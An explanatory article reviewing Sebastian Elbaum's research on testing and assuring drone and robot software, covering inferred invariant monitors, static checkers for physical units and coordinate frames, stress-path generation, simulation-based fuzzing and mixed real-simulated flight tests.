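# Sebastian Elbaum's research on testing and assuring software for autonomous robots and drones

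## Why robot software is hard to test, and what early drone flights showed (to 2017)

Sebastian Elbaum is a professor of computer science at the University of Virginia who studies how to find faults in the software of drones, mobile robots and self-driving vehicles. His background is in software testing. In his *Bio* (2025), he writes that the engineering society IEEE made him a fellow for work on testing evolving systems, and the computing society ACM for work on evolving and robotic systems. He spent much of his career at the University of Nebraska, where he co-founded the Nimbus robotics lab, and later co-founded the Laboratory for Engineering Safe Software (LESS Lab) at Virginia. He also co-founded the company Drone Amplified, according to a Computing Research Association profile. His University of Virginia home page dates his move from Nebraska to autumn 2018 and lists Hengle Jiang and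 John-Paul Ore, first authors on the Nebraska drone papers, among his former students.

### Programs that exchange messages

Most of the Nebraska drone work runs on ROS (Robot Operating System), widely used open-source software that lets a robot's separate programs, called nodes, exchange standard messages. A node publishes messages on named channels, called topics, and any other node can subscribe to a topic to receive them. For example, one node might publish the drone's position many times a second, another might use that position to work out which way to fly and publish a command, and a third might pass the command to the motors. A launch file lists the nodes to start, their settings and the topics that connect them, so an operator can reconnect the nodes without changing their code.

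It is easy to make a mistake when rewiring the nodes in a robot's software. Jiang, Elbaum and Detweiler (2016), in *Inferring and monitoring invariants in robotic systems*, give the example of a drone and a ground vehicle whose nodes come from the same source code and differ only in their names. If a developer mixes up the names in the launch file, the ground vehicle's position arrives on the channel meant for the drone's position, even though every message looks correct.

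Settings, like wiring, can cause failures. In *Exploration of Failures in an sUAS Controller Software Product Line*, Purandare and Cohen (2024) changed the settings of a small drone's flight controller one at a time, and 15% of the changes led to failure. When they changed two at a time, almost 40% did. They then tried all 6,561 combinations of eight important options, and more than 48% failed, often because of interactions that the documentation barely covers. To trace such failures to the responsible setting, Hossen and eight co-authors (2023) proposed CaRE, which learns a model of cause and effect between a robot's settings and its performance.

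### Why ordinary tests fall short

A software test needs an input, a run of the program, and an oracle, which is a way to judge whether the outcome is right. Testers look for failures (wrong behaviour when the system runs) to find the faults (mistakes in the software) that cause them. All of this takes little effort for a program that sorts a list, but every part of it is hard for a drone.

A robot's software takes in a continuous stream of noisy sensor readings. The GPS on one drone that Elbaum's group later studied was accurate only to within three metres. The same test can therefore give different results on different runs, so a single pass is weak evidence that the software works. The correct output is also seldom exact. When Elbaum's group tested a drone that lands on a moving platform, they counted a landing as good if the drone touched down, switched off its motors and was still on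 the platform five seconds later. If something else already occupied the platform, the correct outcome was not to land. Tests are also slow and can put the aircraft at risk. One test of the group's water-sampling drone took four or five minutes of flying and another five to ten of emptying vials and changing batteries, and a failed test could end with the drone in a lake.

Elbaum and Claire Le Goues of Carnegie Mellon University chaired a workshop on these difficulties in Detroit in October 2023, with 53 participants from universities, industry and government. In their account of the workshop, *Software Engineering for Robotics*, Le Goues, Elbaum and colleagues (2024) put the physical environment first among the challenges. It makes sensor data noisy and the effect of motors uncertain, and it varies too much for anyone to model in full. Simulators help, but they differ enough from reality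 that faults turn up in the field after extensive simulation, while some faults found in simulation are unlikely ever to occur outside it. Field testing is "still the gold standard", they write. Their account is the considered opinion of specialists, not a measurement, but the flights described below support much of it. Elbaum (2020), in *Program Analysis Meets Autonomous Robots*, adds that robot programs mix "cyber and physical semantics". A number in such a program stands for a length, a speed or an angle, and a program that adds metres to square metres will usually still run.

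### Learning from good flights

Even when nobody can write down the right output, engineers can record flights that went well and look for what they have in common. *Reducing Failure Rates of Robotic Systems though Inferred Invariants Monitoring* (Jiang, Elbaum and Detweiler, 2013) presents a tool for ROS based on this idea. The tool looks for invariants, conditions that held in every observed correct run and are expected to keep holding. It then builds a runtime monitor, a program that watches the running system and reports when one breaks. An engineer writing a monitor by hand for a landing drone will think to check that the drone is above the platform, but may well not think to check that the platform is level or that position reports still arrive at their usual rate.

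The tool first records the messages passed between nodes and ignores what happens inside each program, which keeps the volume of data manageable. For every message a node publishes, it notes the latest message on each topic that node subscribes to, on the assumption that the newest inputs shape the output.

These pairings are the input to Daikon, an existing program that infers invariants by filling in templates. For example, if the template is "*a* is at least some constant" and the first readings of *a* are 1, 1, 2 and 1, Daikon infers *a* ≥ 1. If a later reading is −1, it weakens the condition to *a* ≥ −1. It drops conditions that cannot be weakened to fit the data, and it does not report those based on too few observations.

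Daikon's own templates suit ordinary programs, so the group added others for machines that move. One sets lower and upper bounds on how fast a value changes or how often a message arrives. Another encloses all observed pairs of values of two variables in a convex polygon, written as a set of inequalities *a*ᵢ*x* + *b*ᵢ*y* + *c*ᵢ ≥ 0 that must all hold. The polygon can describe the walls of a room, or the looser relation between a drone's tilt and its acceleration. The tool also splits the recordings by flight mode. Without the split, Daikon would discard "drone and platform are close together", because it is true during landing but false during the chase. The 2016 journal version has templates for the order of events and for which nodes may publish on which topic, and the latter detects the mixed-up names described above.

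Finally, the tool writes the remaining conditions into a new node that checks messages as they arrive. By default, this monitor only raises a warning. The developer can also have it block a message that violates a condition, publish a different one or call another of the robot's functions. This choice depends on the developer's judgement, because a badly chosen reaction can cause a crash. Landing is a favourable case to start with because a drone that breaks off a landing is usually safe.

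### The landing experiment

The test system was a small four-rotor drone that followed an iRobot Create, a research version of the robot vacuum cleaner, and tried to land on a 50 cm square platform on its back. Cameras in the room supplied both robots' positions. The landing software succeeded only about 55% of the time, and the group deliberately left it that way to see if the monitor could compensate. They kept recordings of the 83 successful landings from more than 150 attempts. The recordings held over nine million values of 56 variables, and the tool inferred 1,059 invariants from them in a little over six minutes.

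The group then flew seven scenarios with and without the monitor, which aborted and restarted the landing whenever an invariant failed. They ran the normal scenario 20 times in each condition and the others five times.

| Scenario | Success without monitor | Success with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, in a smaller area than in training | 35% | 95% |
| Wind from a fan | 0% | 100% |
| Platform already occupied (success means no landing) | 0% | 100% |
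| Platform that tips near its edges | 20% | 80% |
| Slow position reports | 20% | 80% |
| Fake positions that lure the drone away | 20% | 80% |
| Fake position with no vehicle there (success means no landing) | 0% | 100% |

Jiang and colleagues report an overall success rate of 23.8% without the monitor and 89.4% with it, and in the journal version they describe this as a fall in the failure rate from 76% to 11%. These totals do not match the rows of their table, which, with the trial counts they state, add up to 10 successes out of 50 without the monitor and 46 out of 50 with it, a fall in failures from 80% to 8%. The discrepancy is small compared with the effect, but with five flights per scenario, a single landing changes a row's success rate by 20 percentage points.

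Jiang and colleagues chose stress scenarios that a developer might not foresee and that the monitor could detect, so the results do not give a failure rate for unexpected events in general. They also compared the monitor only with having no monitor. A simple handwritten rule for aborting bad landings might have achieved part of the same gain, though they report that in four of the seven scenarios only their new kinds of invariant caught the problem.

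The monitor also slowed the drone's landings. In the normal scenario the average time to land rose from 35.5 to 62.8 seconds, and on the tipping platform the drone restarted its landing 16 times in an average trial. Many of those interruptions did not precede any failure. Jiang and colleagues argue that such caution is worthwhile when the loss from a failure exceeds the loss from a corrective action multiplied by how often the invariants break, as when a minute's delay prevents a crash.

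### Flying over water

For the lab's other project, described in *Autonomous Aerial Water Sampling* (2015), Ore, Burgin and colleagues built a six-rotor drone to fly outdoors and collect water for lake scientists. It takes three 20 ml samples through a pump on a tube about a metre long. The drone is not waterproof, but it has to hover roughly a metre above the surface to fill a vial.

The drone filled 81 of 90 vials indoors, over a fish tank. Outdoors, in winds of 1.5 to 5.8 metres per second, it filled 70 of 84, and 11 of the other 14 vials were more than half full. The pump sometimes failed to draw water, silt slowed the mechanism, and changes in altitude lifted the pump out of the water. The software controlled only height and heading. A human pilot steered horizontally because the test channel was three metres wide, about the size of the GPS error.

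A second outdoor series of 75 flights varied the target height. The drone filled 92% of its vials at 0.72 m but only 34% at 1.12 m. The lower height was more dangerous because, in the strongest winds, the drone was on average within 35 cm of the water at its lowest point. The team could collect these data only by overriding the safeguards that would have ended the sampling.

Those safeguards came in layers. The drone carried two ultrasonic range sensors, because the swinging tube could block one of them, and a filter chose the more plausible reading. Sensors along the tube detected water, and the drone climbed if the water reached too high. The tube was designed to break away if it snagged. The top layer calculated risk. Functions that Ore and colleagues call assessors turned sensor readings into individual risks ρᵢ, and a weighted sum τ = Σ *c*ᵢρᵢ gave the total. When an individual risk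 or the total crossed a threshold, the drone climbed, slowed down or flew home. The team wrote some of the assessors, including one that raised the target height when the drone was hard to see, because distant safety pilots had become jittery or reacted too late. Other assessors were invariants learned from test flights with Jiang's method.

The drone went fully underwater once during development, and it worked again after careful drying. The team did not compare flights with and without the risk calculation, so its effect on accidents is unknown. They found that it reacted faster than the backup pilots and that it sometimes stopped the pumping when it was safe to continue. They loosened its limits over time.

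### False alarms and missed faults

As that loosening suggests, safe behaviour can violate any condition learned from a few flights simply because it is new. Jiang and colleagues tested this directly with the water sampler. Their tool inferred 711 invariants from 16 successful indoor flights, and a filter using three more flights cut these to 533. They set aside the 233 polygon invariants because too many reflected coincidence, such as a supposed link between the drone's speed and its heading. One outdoor flight violated 24 of the remaining 300.

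The flight at the lake succeeded despite the 24 violations. Indoors, a camera system had reported the drone's position at least 20 times a second, but outdoors the drone relied on slower GPS. Wind and longer distances also made it manoeuvre harder than it had over the fish tank. A monitor that aborted the mission on such violations would have stopped a successful flight. The team instead used the violations to identify differences between the laboratory and the lake, and changed its indoor tests to match outdoor conditions more closely.

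The monitor can also miss a failure, which is harder to notice. In the one normal landing that failed under the monitor, the drone came in too fast and slid off the platform, but its speed was within the range of the training flights, so nothing in the data marked it as dangerous. The monitor can miss a fault for the same reason if the fault was already present in the recordings. When the water sampler's main developer looked through the inferred invariants, he was surprised to find none requiring the tube's sensor to be wet whenever the pump was on. The group added the condition by hand, checked it against all the recorded flights, and traced the violations to a fault in the pump controller that made the pump run dry. Hundreds of field tests had not exposed the fault, and it had probably already worn out pumps. The inferred list helped, because the missing condition prompted the search,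 but the monitor alone would not have flagged the fault, and noticing the gap required someone who knew what the list should contain.

Elbaum's group later loosened the all-or-nothing rule behind this problem. Daikon discards a condition after a single counterexample that it cannot absorb. Stein, Elbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Conditional System Invariant Generation with Bayesian Inference*, instead estimate how probable an outcome *O* is in a given situation *G*, using Bayes' rule:

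P(*O* | *G*) = P(*G* | *O*) P(*O*) / P(*G*)

The two terms that involve *G* come from the recordings, and P(*O*) comes from earlier data or the developer's assumptions. In one of their examples, the throttle of a car in autonomous mode is at zero with a probability above 99% when a pedestrian is in the roadway. Without the condition, the recordings show only that the throttle is between 0 and 100. In this form, "the sensor is wet, given that the pump is on" could still appear on the list as a rule with exceptions after a few dry readings. A fault that occurred on most flights would still be treated as normal behaviour. Rules that people write in advance do not have this weakness, but somebody has to think of each rule and state it precisely. Schirmer (2026) takes this approach, deriving monitors for drones from aviation safety documents.

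## Finding physical-unit and coordinate-frame errors in robot code (2017 to 2024)

Suppose a robot's program calculates the distance to its goal as `sqrt(err_x*err_x + err_y + err_y)`, where `err_x` and `err_y` are the distances left to travel along two axes, in metres. The `err_y + err_y` should be `err_y*err_y`. If `err_x` is 3 m and `err_y` is 4 m, the true distance is 5 m, but this code gives about 4.12. If `err_y` is −4 m, it gives 1. The program compiles because every variable is a plain number, and 4.12 looks like a plausible distance.

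A program may add two quantities only if they have the same unit. This rule comes from physics, so nobody has to infer it from recorded flights or think of it in advance. *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations* (Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum, 2017) presented Phriky-Units, a tool that looks for violations by static analysis, which examines code without running it. The tool found a distance bug of this kind in the Romeo robot's software, and the developers fixed it as soon as the group asked about it.

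### A table of units for ROS messages

Since the 1970s, researchers have proposed programming languages and libraries that check units, but most require developers to declare the units or rewrite their code, which few robot developers do. Of the 213 robot systems that Ore and colleagues examined, none used a language with built-in units and only three used boost::units, a C++ library that checks them.

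Phriky-Units takes its units from ROS messages. The documentation for these standard messages gives most fields a physical meaning. For example, one field of the message for a robot's own motion holds the robot's forward speed in metres per second. Elbaum's group spent three to four days entering 246 such fields and function results in a table, which can be reused for every program that uses those messages.

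The tool reads a program statement by statement and passes units from one variable to the next. It adds the units' exponents for multiplication, so metres times metres gives m², and halves them for a square root. Addition, subtraction and comparison require equal units. In the distance bug, `err_x*err_x` is in m² and `err_y` is in m, so the tool reports the addition as an error.

The tool cannot find a unit for many variables, or for constants such as 10000. When code multiplies a value with a known unit by one with an unknown unit, the tool treats the result's unit as unknown. The result keeps the known unit only if the other factor is a pure number, and always assuming that would cause many false reports. When code adds two such values, the tool gives the result the known unit, because the units must be equal if the code is correct, and the tool has no evidence of an error if it is not.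 Ore and colleagues call the multiplication rule pessimistic and the addition rule optimistic. The tool marks a report as high-confidence if every unit involved is known, and as low-confidence if any is unknown.

Phriky-Units analyzed the 213 systems, about 934,000 lines of code, in under two hours on a laptop and reported inconsistencies in 11% of them. The group then read the code behind each report. Of the 46 high-confidence reports, 40 were correct, a true positive rate of 87%. The six wrong ones all came from handwritten vector products, where a value in square metres is deliberately stored in a variable for metres. Of the 171 low-confidence reports, only 64 were correct, or 37%. The number of inconsistencies the tool missed is unknown because nobody has a full list of those in the code.

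Most of the 40 correct reports were also less clear-cut than the distance bug. In 33, a variable received more than one unit, for example because a programmer reused a temporary variable or stored a value in a message field that the field's documentation does not allow. Only seven involved adding or comparing quantities with different units.

To find out whether such code worries developers, Ore and colleagues showed eight examples to people at robotics labs and received ten responses from six labs. They asked whether each example was problematic, meaning that it might cause failures or made the code harder to understand or maintain. Of the 80 answers, 45 were "yes", 27 "maybe" and 8 "no". Half of the "no" answers came from one person, who objected that the tool would flag hacks that work.

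The group also ran Phriky-Units on 5.9 million lines of C++ from 3,484 public repositories and found inconsistencies in 211 of them, or 6%. They regard this as an underestimate, since the tool can use only the units it can trace to ROS messages or standard mathematical functions. One message, Twist, accounted for 41% of the misuse. It has three fields for linear velocity and three for angular velocity, but many developers store a heading in the field for turning speed, or use the message for a change in position. This does no harm as long as every node that reads the message interprets it the same way, but a developer who later adds a node and follows the documentation will read an angle as a speed.

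### Writing units down by hand

If developers labelled each variable with its unit, a checker would have far fewer unknowns. In *Assessing the Type Annotation Burden* (2018), Ore, Elbaum and colleagues tested how well people do this by showing 71 programmers short pieces of robot code and asking them to choose one variable's unit from 21 options. Without help, the programmers chose correctly 51% of the time, and a correct answer took 136 seconds on average. Some questions came with a suggestion and a warning that it might be wrong. A correct suggestion raised accuracy to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it to 28%.

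Robotics engineers working on their own code would probably do better than these 71 programmers, whom the group recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Three quarters of them had less than a year's experience with robots or embedded systems. Experience made no significant difference to accuracy, but only three of the programmers had more than five years of it.

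Wrong suggestions matter for any tool that proposes units to developers. Phriky-Units could suggest a unit for only 7 of the 20 variables in the study, and two of its suggestions were wrong. The experiment's wrong suggestions were random, so a tool's more plausible mistakes might mislead developers more often. *An Empirical Study on Type Annotations* (2021) extends the work to 97 developers, who again chose correctly 51% of the time. Showing them three suggestions instead of one kept the benefit of a correct suggestion without the harm of a wrong one.

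### Guessing units from names

When the programmers explained their choices, they most often cited the variable's name. Kate, Ore and colleagues built Phys (2018), a tool that starts from the Phriky-Units table and adds evidence from variable names and from how the program uses each variable. Because programmers do not always choose accurate names, Phys treats every clue as probabilistic.

For names, Phys has a list of 41 common words and word parts with their likely units. The variable `linearSpeedXMps_` contains "speed", which suggests metres per second. The match is five letters long and the longest entry on the list has twelve, so the name scores 5/12. Phys converts this to a probability:

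p = 0.5 + 0.5 × 5/12 ≈ 0.71

In Phys, a probability of 0.5 means no evidence. If a program copies one variable to another or adds the two, they very likely have the same unit, and Phys gives that link a weight of 0.95. If a program takes the sine of a variable, the variable is probably an angle in radians.

Phys joins the clues in a graph and uses belief propagation, which passes probabilities along the graph's edges until they settle. Units inferred in one round can supply new clues for the next, so Phys repeats the process up to four times. It then gives each variable its most likely unit. To limit false reports, by default it reports an inconsistency only if the three most likely assignments all produce one.

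Kate and colleagues illustrate the method with a wheeled robot whose code subtracts a speed in metres per second from a wheel's rotation rate. Phriky-Units misses this error because the speed variable, `q1`, is not part of a ROS message. Phys traces `q1` back through several assignments to a variable with "Speed" in its name and to a velocity command, and infers, with a probability of 0.81, that its unit is metres per second.

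The fault is hard to notice on the robot because the wheels turn in the right direction, but at the wrong speed. For example, a wheel with a radius of 10 cm has to turn at 10 radians per second to move a robot at 1 metre per second. If the controller receives 1 instead, its target speed will be a tenth of what it should be. Engineers often blame the motor controller and make it more sensitive, which can make the robot unstable.

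Kate and colleagues compared the two tools on 90 files. Phys made 246 reports, of which 210 were correct (85%), while Phriky-Units made 121, of which 118 were correct. Phys found 78% more real inconsistencies but made 36 false reports, compared with 3 from Phriky-Units. The comparison favours Phys because the group drew 60 of the 90 files from those in which Phys had already reported something. Many of Phys's mistakes came from variables that programmers used for two quantities, such as a `run_vel` that held both a forward speed and a turning speed.

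### Mismatches that developers intended

In these counts, a report is "correct" if the units do not match, whether or not the robot misbehaves. In *Is it a Bug?* (2024), Canelas, Tabor and colleagues, including Ore, who had helped build both tools, examined 180 reports from Phys to see why developers had written the flagged code. They set aside the false reports and sorted the rest by whether the developer had meant to mix the units and could have avoided it. Only a minority were ordinary programming errors.

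Some of those errors were serious. One program calculated a robot's turning rate correctly but, because of a typo, published the change in angle instead, which could make a heavy robot turn sharply. Other mismatches were deliberate but bad practice, such as using a single constant, `max_velocity`, to limit both forward speed and turning speed. That code works until someone changes the constant with only one of those speeds in mind.

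The rest came from standard techniques in robotics. A differential-drive robot steers by turning its left and right wheels at different speeds, and its code often subtracts the turning speed directly from the forward speed. Similarly, simple controllers multiply an angle error by a constant and use the result as a turning speed. Canelas and colleagues argue that tools should ignore these patterns, because developers who see too many irrelevant reports stop trusting the tool.

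They call the mismatch in differential drive inevitable, which goes too far. The textbook formula multiplies the turning speed by half the distance between the wheels, which makes the units agree. Code that omits this factor is exact only if the wheels are two metres apart or a later setting compensates. Likewise, a controller's constant could have the unit "per second", but a bare number in the code doesn't specify one. Even if the developer intended the shortcut and the robot drives well, the code contains an assumption that could fail on another robot.

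This may be why the labs in the earlier survey were more concerned. One example they were shown came from a route planner that added a squared force to a squared torque. Seven of the ten respondents called it problematic and three said "maybe". Canelas and colleagues classified code from the same planner as an intentional control technique. The respondents saw only a short extract, while Canelas and colleagues could read the surrounding code, and neither group observed what the robot did. The true positive rates of Phriky-Units and Phys measure how often the tools are right about units, but the share of their reports that developers should fix is lower.

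### The same unit in a different frame

A program can't directly combine two measurements in metres if they use different frames of reference, which are coordinate systems with their own origins and axes. For example, a robot's camera might locate an obstacle two metres ahead of the lens, while the robot plans its route on a map whose origin is in the corner of the room. To place the obstacle on the map, the program has to apply a transform, which shifts and rotates the coordinates from one frame to the other. A simple commercial robot can have as many as 81 frames. ROS reduces the work by linking frames in a tree, so developers define transforms only between neighbours and ROS combines them for any other pair. However, ROS does not check that a transform is correct.

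*PhysFrame* (Kate, Chinn and colleagues, 2021) extended unit checking to coordinate frames. The tool assigns each variable a frame and records how each transform changes frames, including which way the axes point before and after. It then tracks this information through the program and checks it against ROS conventions, such as the rule that the x, y and z axes of a robot's body point forward, left and up.

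The main example for PhysFrame is code that connects ROS to ORB-SLAM2, a program that builds a map from camera images. ROS axes point forward, left and up, while ORB-SLAM2 axes point right, down and forward. The code should convert coordinates from the ROS axes to the ORB-SLAM2 axes, move them from the camera frame to the map frame, and convert them back, but it omits the last step. A point one metre straight ahead is (1, 0, 0) on the ROS axes and (0, 0, 1) on the ORB-SLAM2 axes, so ROS interprets the unconverted point as one metre straight up. PhysFrame finds the fault by multiplying the fixed rotations in the code and detecting that the resulting axes are those of ORB-SLAM2 instead of ROS.

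PhysFrame reported 190 possible errors in 180 ROS projects, and Kate and colleagues judged 154 of the reports (81%) correct. Few resembled the ORB-SLAM2 fault. In 92 of the 154, the developer had not named the frame of some published data. The group classified 16 of the 154 as correctness problems and the other 138 as "technical debt", meaning code that is hard to maintain or may fail when someone reuses it. The tool was weakest on wrong transforms, where only 8 of 17 reports were correct. One difficulty is that a 90-degree rotation in the code may convert between two sets of axes or may describe a part mounted sideways.

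The group sent 52 of the reports to developers of active projects and received 18 replies. In 15 cases the developers fixed or acknowledged the problem, and in three they declined to act, for example because they did not expect anyone else to use the code. Developers had already found or fixed another eight of the problems on their own. These responses are better evidence that some of the reports are worth acting on than the researchers' own judgement, though 34 reports went unanswered.

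### Centimetres, metres and later tools

Phys represents every length as metres, so it cannot detect code that mixes centimetres with metres. *SA4U* (Taylor, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from ArduPilot, a widely used open-source program for flying drones. To predict how close the drone will come to an obstacle, the code subtracts a distance in metres from one in centimetres. If an obstacle is 500 cm away and the drone flies towards it at 2 metres per second for one second, the code subtracts 2 from 500 and predicts a gap of 4.98 m instead of 3 m. Taylor's group was separate from Elbaum's, although Xiangyu Zhang of Purdue University worked on Phys, PhysFrame and SA4U.

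SA4U tracks coordinate frames as well as units, and records each unit's scale as a power of ten to distinguish centimetres from metres. It does not depend on ROS, and neither ArduPilot nor its main open-source rival, PX4, is built on ROS. SA4U takes some units from the definitions of the messages that drones exchange with ground stations, and infers others from simulated flights. If a variable always stays close to the simulated altitude in metres, SA4U infers that the variable is in metres.

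Taylor and colleagues used SA4U to find 14 previously unknown bugs in ArduPilot and PX4. Phys found none of them, mostly because they involved coordinate frames. In five randomly chosen files, 12 of SA4U's 32 reports were wrong. Most of the mismatches Phys reports may be intentional, but accidental ones can crash an aircraft. Taylor and colleagues cite a study in which unit errors made up more than 10% of the bugs in drone firmware, and over 30% of those errors caused crashes.

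Work on languages with declared units has continued with *Decidable By Construction* (2026), in which a compiler combines the units the programmer declares and rejects mismatches before the program runs. For example, it accepts force minus mass times acceleration but rejects force minus mass times velocity. This gives firmer guarantees than guessing units from names, but it does not help with the large amount of existing robot code that declares no units.

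Language models can now repair much of that code. In *RoboDx*, Dan (2026) gave coding agents robot navigation software with deliberately inserted faults, including wrong coordinate transforms, and accepted a repair if the simulated robot then drove correctly in hidden tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 98 of 100 tasks. However, on the two-fault tasks that Dan analysed, only 17 of its 49 accepted repairs removed both faults. Once the model had repaired one fault, the one it left behind caused no test to fail.

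A static checker reads the code regardless of how the robot drives, so it can find a fault of this kind if the fault breaks the rules of units or frames. Most of the faults that Opus left were constants with the wrong value, which a checker would not have found because a speed limit that is too high, for example, is still in metres per second.

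## Testing drones and vehicles in simulation and in the physical world (2018 to 2023)

A speed limit that is too high causes harm only when the robot drives fast in a tight space, so developers find the error by running the robot in such a space. They do much of this testing in simulators, where crashes damage nothing. But even a simulator can run only a tiny share of the possible tests, and its results are subject to the simulation-reality gap, the difference between how a system behaves in a simulator and in the physical world.

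Elbaum's group at Virginia worked on both problems. In *A 5 year journey in making autonomous systems more dependable*, Elbaum describes the aim as testing that considers a system's physical state as well as its "cyber state". The group used a robot's speed, size and possible movements to decide which tests were worth running.

### Flight paths that strain a drone

A drone that flies well along a straight corridor may hit the wall of a winding one. *Feasible and Stressful Trajectory Generation for Mobile Robots* (Hildebrandt, Elbaum and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that automatically searches for difficult paths, each a list of waypoints that the drone has to visit in order. In a 30 m cube with 250 possible waypoints, there are about 15 million paths of three waypoints and 4 × 10¹¹⁷ paths of fifty. The drone cannot fly most of the longer ones because they include turns or jumps that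 its motors cannot produce.

The tool rules these out with a physical model of the drone. Starting from the drone's current position and speed, it tries five settings for each of the four motors, which gives 5⁴ = 625 combinations, and calculates where each would take the drone in one time step. It then draws the smallest convex shape around the results and considers only the waypoints inside it. The tool scores each remaining path by how much it is likely to strain the drone. It extends the five highest-scoring paths by another waypoint and repeats the process until the paths reach the required length.

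Hildebrandt and colleagues ran the search for two hours each with the full model, with a cruder rule that the drone can reach anything within 18 m, and with no model. For paths of three waypoints, the search without a model did best because it spent no time on calculations. For paths of eight, the full model produced 85 valid paths and the other two methods produced none. They also used the full model to determine which paths were valid, so the result shows that the search is efficient, but not that a real drone could fly every path. The tool also makes the simplifying assumption that the drone is level whenever it reaches a waypoint.

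The group measured strain by the drone's maximum deviation, the furthest it strayed from the straight lines between waypoints. They wrote three scores by hand, which favoured high speed alone, high speed with 90-degree turns, and high speed with 180-degree turns, and trained a fourth on earlier simulated flights. They then tested four controllers, the programs that turn a planned path into motor commands, on a simulated racing drone.

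Paths chosen with the best handwritten score for each controller had a higher average maximum deviation than valid paths chosen without a score. The increase was 70% and 76% for two controllers that fly from one waypoint to the next, 69% for one that plans a smooth curve, and only 10% for one that flies at a constant 2 metres per second. The average increase across the four controllers was 55.9%, against 41.3% for the learned score. This comparison favours the handwritten scores, because a developer would have to try all three to know which worked best for each controller. A large deviation is also not always a fault, since the controller that plans a smooth curve is supposed to leave the straight line.

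The group then flew a commercial drone, the Parrot Anafi, in an outdoor cage. They trained the score entirely in the manufacturer's simulator, where paths chosen with it increased the maximum deviation by 26% on average. The same paths caused a similar increase outdoors, with more variation because of wind and GPS errors. About 70% of the paths chosen with the score deviated by more than 4 m, compared with 30% of those chosen without a score. The largest deviation was 6.2 m.

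This is good evidence that a simulator can help choose tests for a real drone, at least for this model. The simulator was less reliable at predicting the outcome of a particular test. On one path, the simulated drone stopped climbing at a waypoint at 29.9 m, while the real one climbed to about 31.3 m, above the flying area's 30 m limit. A developer who had seen only the simulation would not have known to leave room for the overshoot.

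### Learning from near misses

Fuzzing finds failures by running a program on many automatically generated inputs. Modern fuzzers use the results of earlier runs to choose later inputs. In *Fuzzing Mobile Robot Environments for Fast Automated Crash Detection*, Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2021) adapted the technique to robots, for which an input is a scene with a starting point, obstacles and a goal. They compared random selection with two fuzzers. Base-Fuzz learns which scenes led to crashes but treats every setting as an arbitrary label. Phys-Fuzz adds information about the robot's size, its likely path and how close it came to hitting something.

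For example, Base-Fuzz does not capture that an obstacle at 0° is close to one at 350°. Phys-Fuzz represents an angle θ by the pair (cos θ, sin θ), which is almost the same for both. It also computes the shortest path to the goal and the total amount the robot must turn along it.

Phys-Fuzz grades each run by time to impact, which it calculates throughout the run from the robot's sensor data. It finds the one-second period with the lowest average, *v*, capped at 10 seconds, and converts it to a score:

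h(*v*) = 10(1 − e^(−*v*/5))

Phys-Fuzz's scoring formula separates crashes from near misses more sharply than it separates one safe run from another. A crash scores 0 and a miss by one second scores 1.8, while misses by nine and ten seconds score 8.3 and 8.6. Phys-Fuzz predicts the score of a new scene from the most similar scenes it has already run. It then runs the 50 new scenes that appear most dangerous and updates its predictions.

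The test robot was a simulated Husky, a four-wheeled vehicle about a metre long. It started inside a U-shaped obstacle and had to drive to the inside of another one 10 m away. Woodlief and colleagues created 5,184 scenes by varying the position, orientation and dimensions of the obstacles. They ran each scene five times, and 1,340 of the 25,920 runs, or about 5%, ended in a collision. The three methods chose scenes from this stored set, so none could benefit from a lucky run.

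Over seven days of computing time, Phys-Fuzz found 56.5% more failures than random selection and 7.0% more than Base-Fuzz. LESS Lab's *Verification and Validation of Robotic Systems*, a page of project summaries, also gives figures for simpler scenes over 24 hours, where the leads were more than 125% and about 40%. To put these on one scale, suppose that random selection finds 100 failures:

| Scenes and duration | Random | Base-Fuzz | Phys-Fuzz |
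|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler scenes, 24 hours | 100 | about 160 | about 225 |
| More complex scenes, 7 days | 100 | about 146 | about 157 |

In the complex scenes, then, most of the gain came from learning from past results, which any fuzzer can do, and the physical information added little. This is discouraging for Phys-Fuzz because even the complex scenes contained only two obstacles, far fewer than a warehouse or a street. However, the two comparisons ran for different lengths of time, and a lead should shrink over time when all the methods are searching the same limited set of scenes.

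Grading near misses also helps most before the first crash, when Base-Fuzz has nothing to learn from. That period was short in the study because about one run in 19 ended in a collision. Phys-Fuzz would probably be more useful for a well-tested robot that seldom crashes, but the study did not include one.

ANYbotics, a maker of four-legged robots, has since tried a related approach, spending six months testing five of its navigation algorithms with a tool that searches for difficult environments. In a survey, users said the tool had uncovered critical failures, though their opinion is weaker evidence than a count of faults found and fixed.

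These methods find crashes but not their causes, and a hundred crashes may come from one fault. In *Automated Environment Reduction for Debugging Robotic Systems*, von Stein and Elbaum narrow down the cause by removing objects from the scene. Their tool divides the objects into groups, for instance by position, and runs the robot with one group at a time, starting with the group nearest the crash. If the same failure occurs, the tool discards everything else and divides that group again. In three simulated scenes with the Husky, including a ditch and a pile of rubble, it removed 78% of the objects on average and over 95% in the best case, within two hours. The tool can miss failures that occur only in some runs. When a group does not reproduce the failure, it tries three more times, but a failure that occurs in a quarter of runs has a 32% chance, or (3/4)⁴, of not appearing in any of the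 four. The tool also does not account for objects that depend on each other, such as a plank that leans on a wall.

### A real drone and a simulated gate

Hildebrandt and colleagues ended their work on stressful paths by suggesting flying a drone in the real world among simulated obstacles. Hildebrandt and Elbaum (2021) built a system that does this, described in *World-in-the-Loop Simulation for Autonomous Systems Validation*. The system runs the same test in a simulator and in the physical world at once, keeps the simulated drone at the real drone's position, and combines the sensor data from both.

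The system processes the data in three steps, which developers can adapt to each sensor. It first transforms the simulated and real readings so that they match in format and viewpoint. It then filters out unneeded data, for example by keeping only the orange pixels of a simulated image to isolate an orange gate. Finally, it merges the readings, in this case by laying the gate over the real camera image. The drone's software receives the combined image and steers as if the gate were there. If the drone flies into the simulated gate, the test fails but the drone is undamaged.

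Hildebrandt and Elbaum tested the system with two simulators and a commercial drone. Some tests passed in simulation but failed in reality, and the mixed set-up detected those failures with much less risk to the drone than an ordinary field test.

Because the drone really flies, the test avoids errors from simulating its motors or the air around it, and most of what its camera records is real. The gate is still simulated, and its edges, colour and shadows may differ from those of a real gate, so the drone might recognise one and miss the other. The simulated gate also cannot disturb the airflow or push back on the drone, so a test cannot show what would happen after a collision.

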